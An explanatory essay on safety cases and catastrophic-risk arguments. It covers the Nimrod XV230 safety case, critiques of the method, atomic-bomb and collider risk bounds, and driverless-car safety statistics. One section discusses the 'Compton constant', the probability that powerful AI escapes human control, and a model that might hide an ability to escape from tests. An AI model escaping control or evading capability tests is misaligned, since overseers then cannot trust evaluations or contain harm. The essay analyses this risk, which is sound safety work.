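BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

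BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning they still needed work, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air pipe, was both. The safety case listed the danger, but nobody had assessed it properly.

At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the safety case, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that officials signed off the supposedly complete document during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged "a number of failings" in how the company had applied its own procedures.

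The ministry's team then graded the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader said in evidence that the hazard analysis had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher rating would have led to further action. As with the 737 MAX, one wrong classification meant that no closer look was required.

The reviewers approved the safety case largely because they had not read it properly. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to a critical meeting and later signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew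 it existed. The ministry's own team decided that H73 was tolerable, so Haddon-Cave was too generous to the ministry when he said in his speech that the safety case was "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer.

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who believe this, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork. But by the same arithmetic as for the payments agent, 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind shows only, with 95% confidence, that the fleet would average fewer than about one every ten years. Even that assumes that the planes and their use stay the same, and both had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment had been on the planes for only about half of those 30 years, the planes were ageing, and the RAF had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s.

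### Evidence collected for a conclusion

Someone whose job is to show that a plane is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because the people writing them argued that equipment was safe instead of examining how hazards might make it unsafe. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a plane has had nine fuel leaks, all of which mechanics found and repaired. An engineer trying to show that the plane is safe might cite the repairs as evidence of good maintenance, without considering how the leaked fuel could have caught fire.

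Nancy Leveson, the system-safety engineer whose work influenced Dobbe, criticised safety cases more broadly, opposing their use as the basis for American regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article. Her first reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Reviewers are prone to it as well as authors, so a review may not correct an author's bias.

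Leveson also doubts that regulators could evaluate every kind of argument a company might present. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted probability calculations instead. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable without understanding the designs, and he had no answer.

She also objected that the United States had too few inspectors for a safety case system. It had about 60 for 3,500 offshore installations, or one for every 58, while Britain had roughly one for each installation and Norway had about 100 for 105. With so few inspectors, she expected the system to end up providing no adequate oversight. She added that some of the American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape rules that required rigorous hazard analysis.

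Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. These might have worked well for the Nimrod, because keeping fuel away from hot surfaces is an old and simple rule. They are less help with a new technology, since people usually have to discover how it fails before they can write rules to prevent it. Her point about expertise is harder to answer, because an argument that nobody on the regulator's side can follow gives the public very little protection, however carefully the company wrote it.

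### Fallacies in three safety cases

In 2006 John Knight, who had run with Leveson the experiment on 27 versions of a program, helped study how often real safety cases contain bad reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public safety cases and chose three that readers could follow without specialist knowledge. Two of the researchers looked for fallacies separately, then agreed on a combined list.

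| Subject of the safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between planes over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

According to the first safety case, there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. It gave four reasons, but three of them were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. The total of 29 fallacies makes this safety case look somewhat worse than it was, because 15 of them were the same faulty inference repeated.

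The airspace case was based on the reasoning that if each region was safe, the whole airspace would be safe. It did not cover what might go wrong when a controller in one region hands a plane over to a controller in the next. The Swiss case was much better, though its claim covered the next ten million years. It mainly lacked evidence that its estimates of uncertainty were in fact pessimistic, and an account of which accident scenarios the experts had rejected and why.

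Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Their sample was small, and both European safety cases were preliminary. Even so, the disagreement between the reviewers is worrying. In the airspace case, A found 10 fallacies and B found 8, but only 4 were the same. A therefore found half of B's fallacies. If they worked independently and every fallacy was equally easy to spot, this suggests that A found about half of all the fallacies. There would then be about 20 in total, including 6 that neither reviewer found. Since some fallacies are harder to spot than others, the true total was probably higher.

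The study's final list of 33 fallacies leaves out deliberate deception because Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. Haddon-Cave's account of the 2004 meetings suggests that this assumption was optimistic.

### Whether the method was to blame

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod document broke the method's own rules. The ministry's standard required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system was safe, and a document with 40% of its hazards open could not meet that requirement. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which answers criticisms from both Haddon-Cave and Leveson, adds that anyone writing a good safety case must also try to understand why the system may be unsafe.

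Work on the Nimrod's safety case also began far too late, more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should build a safety case from the beginning of development, while it can still influence the design. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that an old system should have had. They wanted engineers to look for hazards that still needed action, and to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe".

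Haddon-Cave accepted much of this defence. He recommended keeping safety cases and called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

The Nimrod document clearly breached the method, but this defence is only partly reassuring because other safety cases have had similar problems. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, obscure language and a failure to separate minor hazards from catastrophic ones. Lord Cullen had heard complaints like these about railways during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. If organisations in different industries keep misusing a method in the same ways, the method has a practical weakness, even if its textbooks warn against the misuse.

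Andrew Rae, a safety researcher who replied to Leveson on the mailing list, said that safety cases ought to be better than prescriptive rules if people did them properly, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did, with the possible exception of rail. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he would have to stop insisting the car was safe.

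### Independent review, objections and risk cases

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but its independence from BAE Systems was of little use when it approved reports it had not read. An independent reviewer needs the full list of open hazards, enough time and knowledge to examine them, and the freedom to refuse approval without losing future work. Kelly warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge it. The results from Greenwell and colleagues are also a good reason to use several reviewers.

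Regulators could also require authors to search for reasons why their claims might be false, record each possible objection (called a defeater), and then either show that it fails or change the system. One objection to calling H73 tolerable might have been that refuelling can spill fuel into the bay with the hot-air pipe. Answering it would have required finding out where overflowing fuel went. But the people listing the objections may also want to dismiss them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

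Another option is for different people to argue that a system is unsafe. Some AI safety researchers suggest that regulators should consider this "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because Haddon-Cave used "risk case" to mean something else. He wanted the ministry to replace its safety cases with shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", so its writers would still have argued that the risks were under control. Feakins and colleagues themselves point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The ministry's manual, the Military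 Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the name "safety case" and uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls. The ministry's decision is therefore little evidence on whether a separate team should argue that a system is unsafe.

Having a separate team do this seems the most promising of these remedies. A team told to argue that a Nimrod could catch fire would probably have started with fuel and hot pipes, though that is easy to say in hindsight. It would need access to the maintenance records and the people who worked on the planes. The regulator would then have two long documents to judge instead of one, which makes Leveson's worry about expertise more serious. The team's failure to find a convincing danger would be good evidence of safety only if it had looked hard in the right places.

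### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who develop safety case methods themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports from successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Few safety cases are public, and a company is unlikely to pay to put the same system through two approval methods so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues note that most other safety activities have the same problem.

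Comparisons between countries and industries don't settle whether safety cases improve safety. Britain uses safety cases and has a very good record on workplace deaths, but Leveson says that its record was already exceptional a century before it adopted them. She also points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines have excellent records without them. Her examples are no better controlled than the British one, since airliners have also benefited from decades of investigating crashes and correcting designs. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) compared regulation that sets goals with regulation that prescribes methods, but reached no definitive conclusion about which works better.

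Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average and then adopts safety cases. If they halve the rate, the industry can expect two accidents in the 20 years before the change and one in the 20 years after. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of fewer accidents in the second period than in the first.

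Researchers could answer smaller questions sooner. Rae suggested testing whether an explicit safety argument helps reviewers find weaknesses, and whether reviewers find fewer when they are led to believe that a system is probably safe. An experimenter could plant known flaws in several safety cases and count how many each group of reviewers found. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' work. They argue that some of these explanations should describe harmful effects, because a safety case costs money that an organisation might otherwise spend on other safety activities.

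## Ruling out a catastrophe that has never happened

Accident records provide little evidence about whether safety cases work, and they are no help with a disaster that nobody would survive. Physicists have twice had to argue that an experiment would not destroy the world, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. With no accidents to study, they relied mainly on theory and astronomy. Critics then asked how far anyone should trust such an argument when a mistake could kill everyone.

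### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller worried that its heat might also start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if a bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy made the nitrogen around them fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

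Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, took a train that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. But Bethe recalls in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", and that he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

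Burning air can spread the reaction only if fusion adds energy faster than the air loses it. Fusion produces fast-moving nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin calculated the gains and losses at each temperature and called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". If the safety factor was below 1, the air could keep burning.

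Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one calculation, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. Even then the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. They calculated that heating enough air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The first atomic bomb, detonated in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

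They wrote this report in August 1946, a year after the test. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) makes the common mistake of dating it to about six months before the test. Physicists had done similar calculations during the war, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. But the 1946 argument may be better than the one people relied on when the test took place. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

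The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But on the last page, Konopinski and his co-authors could not exclude a "distant" possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

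The conclusion has held up. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion with a purpose-built accelerator and found that it was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even if the ocean had 20 times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested was 50 megatons. Theory was particularly useful here because the 1946 calculation covered every temperature and so applied to bombs that nobody had built yet, whereas testing one bomb could not have shown that a bomb 1,000 times larger was safe.

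### Compton's three in a million

The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, and nobody can convert it into a probability of destroying the world. The famous odds of three in a million come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

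The physicist Adrian Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced this figure, and he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Bethe called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

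Compton may never have said it. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent replies that Compton apparently never corrected the story, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives, and infers that he probably did say it. Kent's inference is reasonable, but Compton's failure to correct a story in a Sunday supplement is not strong evidence.

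Either way, the figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it is more interesting as a safety target. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths. If Buck was right, Compton chose this limit without asking any of the people it applied to.

### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a congressman who said the explosion was so far beyond expectations that "you might say it was out of control".

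The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and they treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7 and release tritium, which fed the explosion. The designers understood the relevant nuclear physics but left this reaction out of their model.

The ignition calculation's very pessimistic assumptions did not protect it from this kind of mistake, because they applied only to the reactions it included. If a missing reaction had multiplied the energy gains by 2.5, as lithium-7 did for the yield of Castle Bravo, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6. Even then, the atmosphere would have been safe from the bombs of the time, for the separate reason that they could not heat enough air to the necessary temperature.

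### Cosmic rays, the Moon and dense stars

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would destroy the Earth. Physicists considered three ways this could happen. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

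The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to examine the fears and gather the arguments in one report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The committee relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist or that RHIC could not make them. It also used evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that these collisions resemble the ones in a collider, so the Moon's survival is evidence that the collider's collisions are harmless.

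The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break up or pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow debris, which has more time to interact with its surroundings. A second group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and stars would eventually absorb the strangelets and blow up. Astronomers see few enough exploding stars to limit how often this happens. The group used that limit to calculate an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance that ten years of running RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth.

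Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another problem in 2005. If a catastrophe would destroy every observer, anyone alive to look back will see a history without one, however unlikely their survival was. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using the planet's age. If such catastrophes were common throughout the universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these catastrophes are rare. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on a safety argument with this flaw.

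CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano studied the danger from black holes and gave three arguments against it. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would stop those that cosmic rays create, and its survival would again be good evidence of safety. Third, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even stable, neutral black holes. A black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also destroy such a star quickly, but astronomers can see that these stars have lasted a very long time.

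Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano said at a conference that the chance was below 10^−40 (1 divided by a 1 followed by 40 zeros).

Neither collider has caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if we ignore Tegmark and Bostrom's point, 25 years without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 11%. The safety claim still depends on the arguments that physicists made before they switched the machines on.

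### Kent's objection to the bounds

Kent objected to what physicists had been willing to call safe, though he did not think that RHIC would destroy the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the planet as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the expected number of catastrophes in that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

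After Kent complained, the Brookhaven committee removed its reassuring descriptions and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It added that the theoretical arguments were convincing without the bounds. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible, but points out that the public was originally given a different argument. As far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation after the revision.

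Kent then compared the bounds with ordinary safety policy. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million that everyone dies amounts to 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound in the committee's revised paper, 1 in 100,000, amounts to 60,000. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. But few people would approve an experiment if its supporters could say only that it would kill no more than 60,000 people on average. To match established policy on radiation, Kent argued, the risk should be no higher than about 10^−15 a year, or one in a million billion. That is one expected death every 170,000 years, and he thought that counting future generations could justify a much stricter limit.

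Kent's arithmetic is hard to fault, but it is difficult to show that a risk falls below his limit. The bound from exploding stars is about 2 million times too weak to do so, and even Tegmark and Bostrom's is 1,000 times too weak. Only theory could show that a risk is so small, but theorists make mistakes far more often than once in a million billion arguments.

His advice on procedure is easier to follow. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. At RHIC, physicists instead worked out the bound on the risk first and then judged whether it was good enough. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes a stronger proposal from the American judge Richard Posner, who wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival.

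### The chance that the argument is wrong

The most useful analysis of such claims came from three researchers at Oxford. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

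where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report usually gives only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, disaster is unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. Then

> P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the report claims. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

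Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model can omit something, as at Castle Bravo. Or somebody can make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

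If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The argument from exploding stars took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to establish.

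The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless gives no reason to think that dropping one is dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would stay at about one in a billion. Bethe would presumably have put this chance close to zero for igniting the atmosphere. Ord and colleagues argue that a low figure also needs to be justified. For illustration, they suppose that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that its safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

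This shows that a report with a single argument, on any subject, cannot support a figure like 10^−40. It does not show that the LHC was dangerous, because the formula gives no way to work out its inputs.

### Why a second argument helps more than a tighter bound

Someone who wants to reduce the one-in-a-million figure could tighten the bound or look for another argument. Unless stated otherwise, the table assumes that any sound argument limits the risk to one in a billion. It also assumes that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if every argument fails.

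| Evidence | Chances of disaster in a billion |
|---|---|
| One argument, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 1,001 |
| The same argument, with its bound tightened to one in a trillion | 1,000 |
| A second, independent argument, equally reliable | 2 |
| A second, independent argument with a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw | 101 |
| A second argument that fails in half the cases where the first does | 501 |

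Making the bound a thousand times tighter barely reduces the risk. A second, independent argument as good as the first cuts the risk by a factor of about 500, because both would have to be wrong. Even a fairly poor one cuts it by a factor of ten.

Independence matters here for the same reason as with a reactor's backup generators. The three LHC arguments are a good example, since the one about dense stars was designed for the case where the theory of evaporation is wrong. But they are not completely independent, because the same two physicists made all three and they rely on some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that a risk exists while another tries to assess it objectively.

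### A "Compton constant" for AI

Tegmark, who had corrected the collider argument in 2005, later applied Compton's story to AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In May 2025 Tegmark called on companies building superintelligence to calculate this probability, and said that feeling good about their systems was not enough. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

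The name is unfortunate, since Compton's number probably did not come from a calculation. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported.

They also note that the constant would cover only one attempt to control a superintelligence. If any failure is permanent, the total risk grows with each attempt. With one attempt a year and a 1% risk each time, humanity would have an even chance of losing control within about 69 years, or in less than seven years if the risk were 10%.

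A more basic problem is that no established theory yet supplies P(X | A) for AI. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin could compare energy gained with energy lost because physicists already understood the forces between nuclei. Nobody has comparable equations for whether a trained model will seek power. AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, a natural experiment that has run for billions of years with results astronomers can observe. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not agree even roughly on the probability of losing control of AI. They report that Geoffrey Hinton considers it the likely outcome, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability at 10% to 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it negligible.

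*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such estimates by comparing them with the warnings engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who cannot avoid a decision have to work with rough expert judgement. This is a good reason to take the estimates seriously, but it does little to justify calling one of them a constant, because that word suggests that companies could measure it and would all get the same answer.

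The formula from Ord and colleagues is still useful for AI, mainly against claims that the risk is tiny. It makes little difference to an estimate like Amodei's, because a small chance of error in the argument hardly changes a risk of 10%. But suppose a company says its model has a one in a million chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, because it failed every test of its ability to escape. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed an ability, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they did, the risk is about 1 in 2,000. Running the same tests a thousand more times would hardly change that estimate. The company would do better to find a separate reason for confidence, such as safeguards that would hold even if the model could escape without them.

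People can also reject some risks without an exact figure. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Anyone sensible would refuse without needing to know whether the risk was really 0.5% or 2%. For AI, Amodei's range is far above any limit that Kent or even Buck's Compton would have accepted, while LeCun's view might be within it. Stating the risks more precisely would not settle that disagreement. Kent's procedure would at least require governments to choose a limit before a company builds the system, and independent experts to say whether anyone has a good enough argument that the system meets it.

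## Judging driverless cars against human drivers

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and police records show roughly how often human drivers crash. People can therefore judge a driverless car by comparing it with the drivers it would replace. Driving is the only field in which people have defined an AI system's safety by comparison with humans and measured it on this scale.

### Which human driver

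One possible benchmark is the average of everyone who now drives in an area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car safer than this average would reduce harm if it replaced drivers at random, but the standard is low. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, notes that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If sober drivers had the other 59% and drove nearly all the miles, their rate of fatal crashes would be about 60% of the average. A driverless car with a rate 20% below average would then have about a third more fatal crashes per mile than a sober driver. The real gap is probably smaller, since alcohol did not cause every crash in which it was a factor.

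Britain chose a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles designed to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", so what counts as safe depends mostly on the principles.

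"Careful and competent" is vague, but British courts have experience applying it, because the law defines careless driving as driving below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. Courts use the phrase to judge how somebody drove on one occasion, though, and nobody has worked out how often such a driver would crash.

The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for how vehicles should behave. For example, they should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department decided against a numerical target because it expects too few driverless miles in Britain to show whether a vehicle meets one, and because crash statistics arrive only after it has authorised the vehicle.

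The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Driving examiners make a similar assumption about learners, but a learner who passes can also use a person's general understanding of the world in situations the test didn't cover. A driverless car may lack that understanding, so the yearly check on its actual performance, which the Act also requires, matters more than it would for a person.

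A driverless car can also be compared with the same car driven by a person, which would separate the skill of the software from the benefits of a new car with good brakes and airbags. Nobody has exactly this comparison, but the reinsurer Swiss Re made a similar one with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Over about 25 million driverless miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's lead.

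### How far a car must drive to prove itself

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the same arithmetic as for flight software, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

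It takes much longer to show that a car is slightly *better* than people, because testers have to distinguish two similar rates.

| What testers want to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

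If the improvement were only 5%, the required distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. They also pointed out that the death rate for human drivers changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the human drivers of that year would have been much worse than those of 2013.

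*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates like RAND's are inaccurate when crashes are few, because they rely on the normal distribution. RAND calculated the 275 million miles differently, so the objection does not affect that figure, but it matters for cars that are much safer than people. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, one of RAND's formulas gives about 78 million miles, which must be too low, because even a car that killed nobody would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles if there is one death and 580 million if there are two. A car that is 80% safer would have about one death in 435 million miles, so it could be shown to be safer than people in a small fraction of the billions of miles that a slightly safer car would need.

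### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number Waymo estimates local drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
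|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind, with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These results are too large to be luck. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This may help explain why its advantage is smallest in collisions from behind, since a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit while waiting at a red light.

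Waymo based its comparison with human drivers on police crash records and official mileage figures for the places where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense areas. Finally, it allowed for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%.

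The comparison also has to count the same thing on both sides. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for people as well as for its own cars. Counting crashes for people but crashed vehicles for robotaxis would make an equally safe robotaxi look up to twice as dangerous as a person.

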